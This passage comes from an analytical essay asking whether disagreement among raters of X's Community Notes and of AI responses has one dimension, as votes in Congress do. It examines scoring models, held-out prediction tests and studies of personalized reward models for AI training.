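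That phrase does not directly contradict Marble and Tyler, who would count such opinions as low constraint instead of extra dimensions. Both accounts allow for a public with one modest common dimension and many firm opinions outside it. But those outside opinions affect which outcome a majority would prefer, so they are a problem for the median rule and the other designs that depend on single-peaked preferences, whether or not scaling counts them as dimensions.

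### Political opinions and film ratings

Marble and Tyler contrast these results with film ratings on Netflix, which also form a mostly empty table of people and items. A similar kind of model can predict the missing ratings. The usual method is matrix factorization, which gives each viewer and each film a position on several dimensions, or factors. Held-out predictions stop improving after the first dimension for political questions, but for film ratings they keep improving until there are about 30 or 60 dimensions.

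The contrast makes it harder to dismiss the political result as an effect of the method. It also shows that people can disagree along dozens of dimensions at once, so the single dimension must come partly from something about politics or the questions researchers ask.

Several differences could explain why film ratings need more dimensions than political opinions. Parties combine opinions into packages, but no comparable organization tells people that liking westerns goes with disliking musicals. Film ratings also measure the same taste repeatedly, since a viewer who dislikes musicals may rate a dozen of them, whereas a survey often has one question on marijuana. The amount of data matters too, because a model cannot estimate 30 tastes from one person's 27 yes-or-no answers. But it is not the whole explanation, since the Senate's 645 roll calls also needed only one dimension.

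Whether a designer can use the congressional result depends on whether rating AI responses is more like answering political questions or rating films. A response about gun control could divide raters much as a survey question would. For a poem, a recipe or an explanation of a tax form, raters may differ over length, warmth, detail and caution, which seem closer to matters of taste. Most rating projects probably include some of both.

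The number of dimensions a designer finds would depend partly on how many responses each person rates. If each rater judges only ten or twenty, a model may do best with one dimension even if raters' tastes differ in many ways, because it has too little data to estimate the other dimensions. Finding few dimensions in such data would therefore be weak evidence that raters disagree the way voters do.

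## Community Notes on X

Community Notes, X's fact-checking program, is a much larger test of how people divide when no party organizes them. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A note is usually one or two sentences about a single post, so raters seldom have to accept one claim to support another. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have started similar programs.

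X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a rule called bridging. It uses only their ratings of notes to estimate who usually disagrees with whom.

### The scoring model

X's software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then fits this model:

predicted rating = baseline + rater leniency + note quality + (rater factor × note factor)

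The baseline is the same for every rating, and leniency is a rater's general tendency to find notes helpful. The rater factor and the note factor are positions on a line of disagreement. Their product raises the prediction if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

Without the baseline and leniency terms, this is nearly the formula for roll calls. The rater factor corresponds to the ideal point γ, the note factor to the slope β, and note quality to α, which reflects an item's appeal to someone whose position is zero. Political scientists mostly want to estimate γ, whereas X uses α to decide which notes to display. A note generally needs a quality score above 0.40 and must pass some further checks.

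Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and two raters both have a leniency of 0.1. One has a factor of 0.5 and the other a factor of −0.5.

| Note | Quality | Note factor | Predicted rating, rater at 0.5 | Predicted rating, rater at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The rater at 0.5 likes the two notes almost equally, but only note A has a high enough quality score. If nine in ten raters were at 0.5, note B's ratings would average 0.72, but its quality score would still be 0.1. A large majority on one side is not enough to get a note displayed.

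The software chooses the numbers that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the penalty on quality and leniency is five times the penalty on the factors. The model therefore uses the factors to explain as much of the ratings as it can, and a note earns a high quality score only from approval that the factors don't explain.

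An extra factor would improve predictions and also change which disagreements a note can get credit for bridging. *Two Fault Lines* gives the example of two raters who share a political position but differ in how far they trust public health agencies. If both approve a note, it has bridged a real disagreement. A model with only a left-right factor places them at the same point, so the note gets no credit for bridging that disagreement.

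### Why X uses one factor

X chose a single factor when Community Notes was small. Its documentation says this was "to avoid overfitting" and that X expects to add factors as the data grow. The dataset is now far larger, but every scoring model still represents a viewpoint with one number.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written in part by people who work on Community Notes for X, states that X uses one factor "for practical reasons" and that this works well because the factor captures the main disagreement, which is typically political. Selvam and colleagues worry that with more factors, the system might start bridging differences over writing style, tone or humor.

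These are reasonable grounds for the design, but they do not show that raters disagree along only one dimension. The worry about tone suggests there are more. A second factor could capture tone only if some raters consistently reacted to it differently from others, which would be a second dimension of disagreement, even if X has good reason not to require that notes appeal to raters on both sides of it.

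### Congress as a reason for one factor

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, use the congressional result to justify a single ideology factor. They propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings closely follow note quality once the model accounts for ideology. Their first reason for not adding more ideology factors instead is that research on legislatures and public opinion often finds one dominant dimension. In Congress, they write, one NOMINATE dimension explains over 83 percent of the variation in roll calls, and the second has been negligible since the early 2000s.

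The 83 percent figure probably overstates the fit. It is close to Poole and Rosenthal's share of correctly classified votes, which lopsided votes inflate. Public opinion is a closer comparison than Congress, but the single dimension Marble and Tyler found there predicted individual answers poorly.

Goyal and colleagues' second reason, which does not depend on Congress, is that a typical rater judges fewer than 1 percent of all notes, so a model with more factors might fit noise.

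They also tested a model with two factors, using 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes on political posts, from the six months before the 2024 presidential election. They hid a fifth of the ratings and fitted the standard model to the rest. The average squared error on the hidden ratings was 0.082 with one factor and 0.071 with two, a reduction of about 13 percent. Their own method of weighting raters reduced the one-factor error only to 0.079.

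Goyal and colleagues ran this test to check whether their weighting still helped with two factors, and it did. They do not discuss the larger improvement from the second factor, and they point out that predicting ratings is not the purpose of the system. But their results undermine their use of Congress, because a second factor would not have improved the predictions this much if raters disagreed along only one dimension.

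Their estimates of note quality are better evidence for a single factor. They estimated quality from small random samples of a note's ratings and compared these estimates with the model's estimate after most of the ratings had arrived. With ten ratings, the standard model's error was 0.82 with one factor and 0.96 with two. With 80 ratings the errors were about equal, and with 160 the two-factor model did slightly better.

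The comparison is rough, because each model was judged against its own later estimate. Still, X has to decide quickly, before a misleading post has spread. With few ratings per note, a one-factor model may give better decisions even if raters disagree along two dimensions. This is a good argument for the design, and it doesn't rely on evidence from voting in Congress.

### Evidence for a second factor

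*Two Fault Lines* tested how many factors are needed to predict the ratings. It hid 2 percent of the individual ratings, fitted models with zero to three factors to the rest, and measured each model's typical error in predicting the hidden ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of factors | Error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The second factor improved the predictions by about a quarter as much as the first. The third improved them by only 0.0008 (before rounding), which could reflect a weak third dimension or overfitting. When the researchers repeated the comparison of one and two factors with other random sets of hidden ratings, the second factor improved the predictions every time.

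The errors in the table are square roots of average squared errors, so they must be squared to compare them with the results of Goyal and colleagues. The second factor reduced the average squared error by about 12 percent, close to the 13 percent in their data. The two studies used ratings from different periods and selected notes differently, so the agreement makes it unlikely that the second factor is a peculiarity of one dataset.

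The table is based on 55.7 million ratings that X released in July 2026. Most of the study's other results come from a June release, with 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by 1.07 million people. X keeps only its latest release available, so nobody can now download the June data and repeat the full analysis. The researchers had already compared models with up to two factors on the June ratings, and the second factor improved predictions by a similar amount.

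They also ran a null test to see what the method would find in data with no real pattern. They shuffled the ratings at random but kept the list of notes each rater had rated. A two-factor model fitted to the shuffled data predicted hidden ratings no better than a model without factors, yet its two factors still divided the variation between them about equally. The 57 to 43 percent division found with real ratings is therefore not strong evidence for a second dimension. The improvement in predicting hidden ratings is better evidence, because it did not appear in the shuffled data.

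A second factor might still reflect the subjects of the notes instead of a lasting difference between people. To check, the researchers left out all notes on COVID and Ukraine and estimated each rater's positions from eight other subjects. They then held those positions fixed, used half of the COVID ratings to estimate each COVID note's position, and predicted the other half. They did the same for Ukraine.

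For COVID notes, the error fell from 0.38 without factors to 0.33 with the first and 0.27 with both. For Ukraine notes, it fell from 0.38 to 0.35 and 0.28. The second factor helped more than the first on both subjects, although the model had learned raters' positions from notes on other subjects. Shuffling raters' positions on the second factor removed its benefit. Raters therefore seem to differ in a second way that affects their judgments across subjects.

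### What the factors appear to measure

Notes on immigration, elections and climate differ widely on the first factor, while notes on scams and cryptocurrency mostly lie near zero. *Two Fault Lines* therefore interprets this factor as left-right politics. It also cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who compared X's own factor with separate measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it follows a left-right scale.

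Notes about Ukraine and COVID are on average furthest from zero on the second factor, while notes on immigration and cryptocurrency are closest. The researchers interpret this factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The evidence for that interpretation is much weaker than the evidence for the factor itself, because they did not measure trust directly. In the COVID and Ukraine test, the second set of rater positions was also only weakly related to the second factor in the full data, so the test does not show that trust is what carries over from one subject to another. Part of the factor could reflect other differences, such as how lenient raters are or how extreme their politics are.

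Among people with at least 50 ratings, positions on the left-right factor form two clusters, while positions on the second factor are spread continuously. In the simulated Senates, a wide gap between two parties could hide other dimensions, but here a second dimension is visible despite the two clusters. The gap between the clusters may be too small to hide it. It may also be visible because notes don't usually bundle issues. Each simulated vote changed policy on every dimension at once, while a note usually concerns one claim, and on some subjects that claim divides people mainly by something other than party.

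Notes on immigration, elections and guns vary almost entirely along the left-right factor. Notes on Ukraine, and on Israel and Gaza, vary about as much along the second factor as along the first. If users had written notes only about the first three subjects, one factor would probably have been enough to describe the variation. The number of dimensions researchers find on X therefore depends on what people write notes about, just as it depended in the House on whether abortion and guns came to a vote.

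These results partly support the view that ideology organizes opinion without institutions, since the factor that best predicts ratings still appears to be left-right politics. Two factors are also far fewer than the 30 or more that improved predictions of film ratings. But a designer who generalized from voting in Congress would have missed a second dimension that matters a good deal on some subjects.

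Notes that divide people on the second factor seldom appear on X. *Two Fault Lines* examined notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters by politics. X displayed 71.5 percent of those nearest zero on the second factor, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. A one-factor model rates these divisive notes as lower in quality and doesn't show that people at one end of the second factor find them helpful.

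Adding the second factor would not by itself get these notes displayed, because the two-factor model also gives them low quality scores. X would have to decide how to use the second factor. Requiring agreement across both divisions would reduce the number of notes displayed, and accepting agreement across either one would increase it.

### Where the neutral point lies

Even with the right number of factors, the model may not be able to separate a note's quality from its ideology. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that ratings alone do not determine which position is neutral, and that the ranking of notes by quality can depend on which position is treated as neutral.

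In the example, three people rate two notes. Each rating equals the note's quality plus the product of the rater's factor and the note's factor. Note A has a factor of −1 and note B has a factor of 1. For simplicity, ratings can go below 0 or above 1.

| Rater | Factor if rater 2 is neutral | Factor if neutral is halfway between raters 2 and 3 | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
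| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

If rater 2 is neutral, note A has a quality of 0.8 and note B has 0.6. If the neutral point is halfway between raters 2 and 3, A has a quality of −0.2 and B has 1.6. Both versions reproduce all six ratings exactly, but A is better in the first and B is better in the second. More ratings of the same kind would not show which version is right, because the neutral point can be shifted this way with any number of raters and notes.

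X's software gives only one answer because it penalizes large values, and this penalty moves the neutral point part of the way toward the average rater. Gamba and colleagues show that if note quality is unrelated to ideology, the model is guaranteed to rank notes correctly only when the average rater is truly neutral. If most raters lean one way, the model will overrate notes that lean the same way. A heavier penalty on quality reduces the shift, so X's settings should limit the problem without eliminating it.

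This evidence consists of a mathematical proof and simulations, not tests on X's actual ratings, where nobody knows a note's true quality. The proof also assumes that ratings follow X's formula. In one simulation, raters instead preferred notes close to their own position, as legislators do in the spatial model of voting. X's model then failed to recover the notes' quality, even when the average rater was neutral.

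Moving the neutral point leaves every predicted rating unchanged, so this result does not weaken the evidence for a second factor. Adding a second factor would not solve the problem, because that factor would need its own neutral point. Work on scaling Congress does not show how to choose one, since researchers can predict roll calls from legislators' relative positions without deciding who is neutral. X has to decide, because it chooses which notes to display based on their appeal to a rater at the neutral point.

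Notes that are popular on both sides are fairly safe from the problem, because their factors are close to zero, so shifting the neutral point hardly changes their quality scores. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero before it displays a note.

### What volunteers choose to rate

Ratings may still reflect party competition, because notes concern contested posts and volunteers choose which notes to rate. According to research that Chuai and colleagues review, contributors tend to write notes on posts by people from the other party and to rate political opponents' notes as unhelpful. *Two Fault Lines* found that 71 percent of notes were on the same side of the left-right factor as their writers. The most active tenth of raters supplied 61.5 percent of all ratings.

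Chuai and colleagues studied what happens after X displays a note, using 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note became visible. People with views similar to the writer's gave more positive ratings, and people with opposing views gave more negative ones. About 30 percent of displayed notes later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared, which the researchers attribute largely to opponents' negative ratings. Visibility seems to attract people who want to keep their side's notes up or take the other side's down, which resembles the competition Lee described in the Senate.

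To measure how similar people's views were, Chuai and colleagues described each rater with 200 factors, but this is not evidence that views vary along 200 dimensions. The raters in their model had submitted an average of about 85 ratings each, so the model had more factors for a typical rater than ratings to estimate them from. The researchers also fitted the model to the observed ratings and did not test whether it could predict ratings withheld from it.

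Raters choose which notes to rate, which could make left-right politics look more important than it would if X assigned notes at random. If liberals and conservatives mostly rate notes that please or anger them politically, the data would include few of their opinions on notes that divide people in other ways, and the left-right factor would account for more of the ratings. Self-selection could also contribute to the second factor if people in different countries rate different notes. However, the groups that X assigns by region, country or language account for only about 7 percent of the variation in raters' positions on that factor.

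Testing predictions on held-out ratings does not solve the self-selection problem. Those ratings come from the same volunteers and reflect the same choices about which notes to rate, so a pattern that self-selection creates will predict them too.

X now requests some ratings from contributors, and these could provide a better test. Selvam and colleagues describe a check that recalculates a note's quality score from the requested ratings and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. X introduced the check to prevent coordinated groups from pushing their own notes through. A researcher could use the requested ratings to compare models with one and two factors. If the first factor helped less than it does in the full data, self-selection would partly explain why politics dominates. These ratings would still not represent the public, because contributors chose to join the program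 and the notes concern disputed posts.

The differences between subjects suggest that much of the party divide comes from what people are rating. On average, notes about scams were half as far from zero on the left-right factor as notes about immigration. X displayed 27 percent of the notes on scams and 7 percent of those on immigration. Many people who divide by party over a note on immigration would probably agree that an offer of free cryptocurrency is a fraud, so their party divide on X is a poor guide to how they would judge an AI system's answer to an ordinary request.

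## Ratings of AI responses

AI developers collect large numbers of judgments about responses to ordinary requests and use them to train their models. A rater typically reads a prompt with two responses and chooses the better one. In some projects, raters instead score responses on qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, to these judgments. The reward model can score any response, and the developer trains the AI system to produce responses that score highly.

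If people disagree about the length, tone or caution of AI responses in ways unrelated to left-right politics, these ratings should contain evidence of it.

### Models with and without individual raters

The usual reward model assumes that

probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts their difference into a probability. A difference of 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 73 percent and 3 becomes 95 percent.

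The scores are the same for every rater, so this model has no dimensions of disagreement. It resembles Marble and Tyler's baseline for survey answers, which made the same prediction for everyone. A developer who adopted one dimension because of the evidence from Congress would therefore be using one more than is standard.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback of treating everyone alike. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49 percent prefer another. A system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49 percent of its users. A system with information about each user's preference could satisfy all of them.

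Their solution is to score each response on several features and give each rater a personal weight for each feature. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same structure. With two features, rater i's score for a response is

rᵢ = λᵢ₁φ₁ + λᵢ₂φ₂

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the response's feature scores and λᵢ₁ and λᵢ₂ are the rater's weights. Suppose the features are warmth and length, and response 1 is 2 points warmer and 1 point longer than response 2. A rater with weights of 1 and −1 likes warmth and dislikes length equally. For this rater the difference in scores is 2 − 1 = 1, so the probability of choosing response 1 is 73 percent. A rater with weights of 0.5 and −2 cares more about length. The difference is 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability falls to 27 percent.

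The rater's weights take the place of the ideal point in the roll-call formula, and the differences between the responses take the place of the slopes. Unlike the roll-call formula, this model has no separate term for whatever appeals to everyone. If all raters care equally about accuracy, the model still needs a feature for it, even though nobody disagrees about it. The model can therefore have one more feature than there are dimensions of disagreement.

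The ratings also do not determine which features are right. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many combinations of features and weights fit the same data. A model with features for warmth and length can make the same predictions as one with features for "warmth plus length" and "warmth minus length", as long as each rater's weights change to match. Both models have two features, but how to label them is a matter of interpretation.

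### Reasons for choosing a response

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) presents a much-simplified picture of human preferences. It uses choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. The data are the 18,319 conversations, out of 33,000, that were in English, consisted of a single exchange and did not end in a tie.

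The data showed which response each person chose but not why. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list preferences that could explain each choice. It listed 4,469 distinct preferences and grouped them into 230 categories. Only 21 categories appeared in at least 1 percent of the data, and these covered more than 89 percent of the 4,469 preferences. The most common were clarity, which GPT-4o listed for 48 percent of the choices, thoroughness (39 percent), accuracy (29 percent) and conciseness (15 percent).

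Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the 21 categories by showing 50 people 20 comparisons each, telling them which response someone else had chosen, and asking them to select likely reasons from a list. Participants selected "other reason(s)" only 8.35 percent of the time, and the researchers concluded that the categories cover more than 90 percent of human preferences. However, the participants were guessing at another person's reasons, and accepting a plausible reason from a list is easier than noticing that one is missing.

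Vodrahalli and colleagues also describe the categories as capturing most of the variation across individuals. Their method doesn't measure this, because it counts the reasons for choices and never compares one person's choices with another's. If 100 raters all choose the clearer response, clarity explains every choice, but the raters don't disagree, so there is no dimension. If half always want shorter answers and the other half always want longer ones, there are two reasons but only one dimension.

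The study's design makes the second situation likely. The researchers told GPT-4o to describe each preference as wanting more of something, so preferences for short and long answers became separate categories, conciseness and thoroughness. The total of 21 reasons also depends on the 1 percent cutoff. The same 21 reasons could come from a population with no lasting disagreements, one dimension of disagreement, or many.

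Some of the most common reasons for preferring one response to another, such as clarity and accuracy, probably reflect agreement among raters. Vodrahalli and colleagues think these two appear so often partly because Chatbot Arena included models of very different ability. When one response is confused or wrong, most people prefer the other. Differences in taste matter more when the responses are about equally good.

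### Frequent disagreement

People often disagree when they score the same AI response. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each scored five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale. An average of about three people scored each of the 1,761 responses. In 85.3 percent of cases, they did not all give the response the same score.

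Raters could disagree that often even if their opinions did not differ along any dimension. Suppose three raters all think a response deserves a 4, but each chooses 4 half of the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 5 a quarter of the time. The probability that all three give the same score is 0.5³ + 0.25³ + 0.25³, or about 16 percent. Their scores would differ in the other 84 percent of cases, almost as often as the real raters' scores did.

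Either one strong dimension or ten dimensions could produce a similar figure. The number of dimensions depends on whether the same people keep disagreeing with each other, and in how many different patterns. Five responses per person provide little information about that.

Ali and colleagues found that raters differed by gender on some measures and by ethnicity on others. Men rated responses as 18 percent less toxic and 20.9 percent less stereotypically biased than women did, but there was no significant gender difference on sensitivity or emotional awareness. Black participants rated responses as 58 percent more sensitive and 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did, but there was no significant ethnic difference on toxicity or bias.

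If raters differed along only one dimension, the gender and ethnic differences would follow the same pattern across the five qualities, apart from size and direction. The patterns appear to differ, which suggests at least two dimensions. This is weak evidence because a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. The researchers would need to test directly whether the two patterns differ. Demographic groups also explain only part of the disagreement, since women disagreed substantially with other women about toxicity, and men with other men.

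### Taste and random choice

Choices that no common dimension explains could reflect either lasting personal taste or instability, as in the survey answers that Lauderdale and colleagues analyzed.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) examined whether readers who disagreed about fiction were choosing at random. Seven undergraduates read 60 pairs of short stories by AI models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. For each pair, they chose the better story on five qualities, including authenticity and engagement, and then the better story overall. On average, two readers made the same overall choice 51.9 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

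Yet individual readers seemed to have consistent preferences. For six of the seven, the overall choice matched their choice on at least one quality much more often than by chance. Readers also appeared to weight the five qualities differently. The researchers therefore attribute the low agreement to differences in taste rather than careless work, although they describe the clusters of similar readers as exploratory because there were only seven readers.

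However, consistency within a pair does not establish a lasting taste, because a reader who liked a story for any reason, or for none, may also have favored it on several qualities. A better test would estimate each reader's weights from 40 pairs and use them to predict the overall choice in the other 20, using only features of the stories. If the predictions were accurate, the weights would reflect a taste that carries over from one story to another.

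Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the same person may want different responses when casually exploring a subject and when making an important decision. A rater whose choices change over time is therefore not necessarily careless. She argues that preferences have many dimensions, including expertise, culture and personal values. She argues for personalized systems but does not measure how many of these factors are independent lines of disagreement.

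### Real and simulated raters

Shenfeld and colleagues came closer to counting dimensions by comparing models with different numbers of features, which they call base reward functions. They fitted the models to some users and prompts and tested them on others, using 40 of each new user's choices to estimate that user's weights on the features. The predictions improved until the model had about six features and improved little after that.

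The data came from PRISM, a collection of judgments about AI responses by about 1,500 people from many countries. The method requires several people's opinions of the same pair of responses, but PRISM's participants did not judge the same prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate different users and choose responses for them, producing 50 choices for each prompt. The result of six features mainly describes how a language model's choices vary when it imitates different people.

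These choices may not vary the way real people's choices do. In the study of short stories, the researchers also built an automated judge and gave it various personas and examples of human ratings. The judge chose the story from the newer, reasoning-oriented type of model in 98.3 percent of pairs, while the seven readers gave that type 55.2 percent of their votes. The judge was meant to reproduce average ratings, not individual ones, so this does not directly test simulated users. But the result shows that a language model can match average human ratings fairly well in one dataset and still miss most of the disagreement in another.

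Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers, who chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used each volunteer's first 15 choices to estimate that person's weights, then used those weights to personalize responses to the other 15 prompts. Volunteers preferred the personalized response over GPT-4o's ordinary one 67 percent of the time.

This held-out test used real people, but it does not measure how many dimensions they disagree on. The features came from 84 simulated users, each with two tastes that the researchers had assigned from a list of seven attributes, such as length. The 67 percent figure could arise even if the volunteers agreed with one another. If nearly all of them wanted more detail than GPT-4o usually provides, the method could have won most of the comparisons by giving everyone longer responses. Showing each volunteer a response personalized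 for someone else would separate individual taste from preferences that most people share.

Barreto and colleagues used simulated users to test how well their model could learn preferences whose structure the researchers already knew. They wrote formulas for 13 features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each feature, so there were 2¹³, or 8,192, possible users. The researchers did not give the model the formulas, so it had to learn its own features from the users' choices. They then tested it on 500 new users.

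Given only ten choices from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70 percent of that user's preferences on other responses. It handled varied tastes best when it could learn 32 or more features, although the users differed on only 13. The learned features were probably imperfect versions of the real ones, so extra features helped correct their errors. So the number of features that gives the best predictions, even in a held-out test, is not always the number of dimensions on which people disagree.

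Barreto and colleagues also tried giving each new user personal weights on features taken from a reward model trained without distinguishing between raters. This worked no better than treating all users alike. A model trained only to predict average preferences may discard the features people disagree about. Developers may therefore be unable to adapt an existing reward model to individual users by reweighting its features, and researchers who look for dimensions of disagreement among those features may not find them.

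Barreto and colleagues also ran a test closer to real preferences, using eight or ten existing reward models in place of individual users. Developers had trained these models on human choices, but each represents an average over many people. To obtain enough disagreement, they kept only comparisons in which at least three models differed from the majority. The test shows that the method can sometimes predict a new reward model's choices better than a single average can, but it provides little evidence about how individual people differ.

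### Why training data are often poor for counting

Collecting ratings for training and collecting them to count dimensions are different tasks. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's measured error can be from its true error across the whole population of users. If m raters each judge n comparisons, the main part of this limit is proportional to

√((W/n + B)/m)

where W is how much the model's errors vary from one comparison to another for the same rater, and B is how much its average error varies between raters. More ratings from each person reduce only the part that involves W. More people reduce both parts.

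Suppose W and B are equal and a developer can afford 1,000 ratings. One rating from each of 1,000 people gives a limit less than half as large as ten ratings from each of 100 people, so by the formula, one rating per person is better. But one rating isn't enough to tell whether a person who chose a short response likes short responses in general. To count dimensions, a researcher needs many ratings from each person and several people's ratings of each response, even if spending the money differently would be better for training.

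### Mixtures of moral priorities

People can also disagree by ranking the same options in different orders. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such rankings in choices by seven language models. For comparison, they analyzed human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot avoid killing someone. The human choices are judgments about how an AI system should behave, though they are not ratings of AI responses.

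Their model assumes that each choice comes from one of several rankings, called components. The probability of choosing option i over option j is

Σₖ πₖ[cₖ/2 + (1 − cₖ)σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the share of choices that come from component k, θᵢₖ is option i's score in that component, and cₖ is the chance that the decision is a coin flip.

The researchers found three components in the human choices. The largest accounted for 59 percent of comparisons and favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second accounted for 26 percent and favored law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, even at the expense of children and pregnant women. The researchers did not interpret the third, which accounted for the remaining 15 percent.

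Suppose the three components give probabilities of 90, 20 and 50 percent for saving a child instead of an executive. The overall probability is then 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 66 percent. A population with a single ranking and a mild preference for the child could produce the same figure. Only patterns across many pairs of characters can distinguish the two cases.

The percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people. The model pools everyone's choices and can draw a different component for each choice, so it would fit equally well if 26 percent of people always put status first or if everyone did so 26 percent of the time. Only the first case involves lasting disagreement between people. Telling the two cases apart would require recording who made each choice.

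The number of components can also differ from the number of dimensions. Two groups with exactly opposite rankings form two components but differ along only one dimension, like two polarized parties. Three groups can differ along at most two dimensions, because three points always fit on a flat surface. People spread evenly along one dimension could need many components, because no small number of rankings would describe all of them.

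Chawla and colleagues tested their model by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. The model usually predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a model with one ranking. They ran this test only on the language models, so the evidence for three components among the human participants is weaker.

Extra components can also come from confusion. When the researchers asked the models which of two US cities had more people, several models needed more than one component, although the question has a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third of the 50 cities in two components and 41st in its main one. A good fit to several rankings therefore doesn't prove that a model has several systems of values.

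### Instructions and the selection of raters

The argument against using the congressional result assumes that raters do not face the constraints that legislators do. But researchers and companies control much of what raters do. Ali and colleagues gave their participants definitions of all five qualities and checked that they were paying attention. The researchers in the short-story study selected seven readers from 70 applicants, trained them and kept the definitions visible while the readers worked. The readers also had to choose a winner, even if they thought the stories were equally good.

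The instructions a developer gives its raters resemble party discipline, but they should affect disagreement differently. Leaders of two parties pull their members in opposite directions, which makes a single dimension fit the votes better. A developer gives every rater the same instructions, as if a legislature had only one party. If raters follow them closely, disagreement should shrink overall rather than fall along a single dimension.

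Instructions to raters can change how many dimensions their ratings have. If a developer tells raters to ignore style, a disagreement about warmth may disappear from the ratings while a disagreement about caution remains. The ratings would then have one dimension because the developer had excluded another.

Quality filters can have a similar effect. An attention check should remove people who are not reading, whatever their tastes. But if a company dismisses raters who often disagree with the majority, it will also remove attentive people with unusual tastes. One of the training methods that Ali and colleagues compared filtered responses instead of raters, keeping only those on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of cases, so this rule discards most of the data, including all the evidence about who disagrees with whom.

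The discipline on raters seems to have been weak in the studies described here. The seven story readers had the same training and definitions but agreed little more than chance would predict. Even when raters must follow a rubric, it often leaves them to decide how much each quality matters.

### The choice of prompts

Agenda control is a more serious concern, because Ali and colleagues used keywords to select prompts about gender, mostly from collections that researchers had designed to expose bias or harmful behavior. This suited their purpose, since all participants judged the same kind of material. But the ratings cannot show whether people who disagree about gender also disagree about computer code or travel advice.

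The reasons GPT-4o inferred for people's choices in the Chatbot Arena study also varied by topic. Humor and engagement hardly appeared in computer science but mattered in the arts and humanities, so ratings of programming answers alone could miss opposing tastes in humor.

Chatbot Arena's users ask their own questions, which gives them more control over the agenda than most raters have but makes their tastes harder to compare. If one person asks only about cooking and another only about tax law, nobody can tell whether they would choose differently on the same question. PRISM lacked shared prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated choices. To compare raters, researchers must give them at least some of the same questions, and someone has to choose those questions.

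Researchers could compromise by collecting many prompts from users, drawing a random sample, and asking every rater to judge the responses to it. They would still decide how many prompts to use, but not which disagreements the prompts could reveal. A random sample would contain few prompts on rare subjects, so researchers might need a separate sample to detect a dimension that matters only for medical advice, for example.

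### Pairs that vary in several ways together

Developers also choose which responses raters compare. Like a bill, each response combines several qualities, such as length, tone, caution and a position on the subject. Combining them can hide a disagreement even when no quality matters more than the others.

Suppose four raters care about two qualities of a response, caution (more warnings) and coldness (a more impersonal tone). Each rater gives each quality a weight, which is positive if the rater likes it. In every pair the developer shows them, one response is one point more cautious and one point colder than the other, so each rater's preference depends only on the sum of their two weights. The last column shows what would happen if the more cautious response were warmer instead of colder.

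| Rater | Weight on caution | Weight on coldness | Advantage of cautious, cold response over direct, warm one | Advantage of cautious, warm response over direct, cold one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| B | +1 | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| C | −2 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| D | −1 | +2 | +1 | −3 |

In the pairs the developer shows, A and D tend to choose the cautious, cold response, and B and C tend to choose the direct, warm one. One dimension describes all four raters well and puts A and D at the same point, even though their tastes are opposite. A wants the warnings and tolerates the cold tone, and D does the reverse.

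More ratings of such pairs would not reveal the mistake. Testing predictions on held-out choices would not reveal it either, because those choices would also depend only on the sum of the two weights. A second dimension would therefore not improve the predictions. The mistake would show only when the developer tried something new, such as making cautious responses warmer. A would then like them much more, and D would much prefer the direct, cold alternative.

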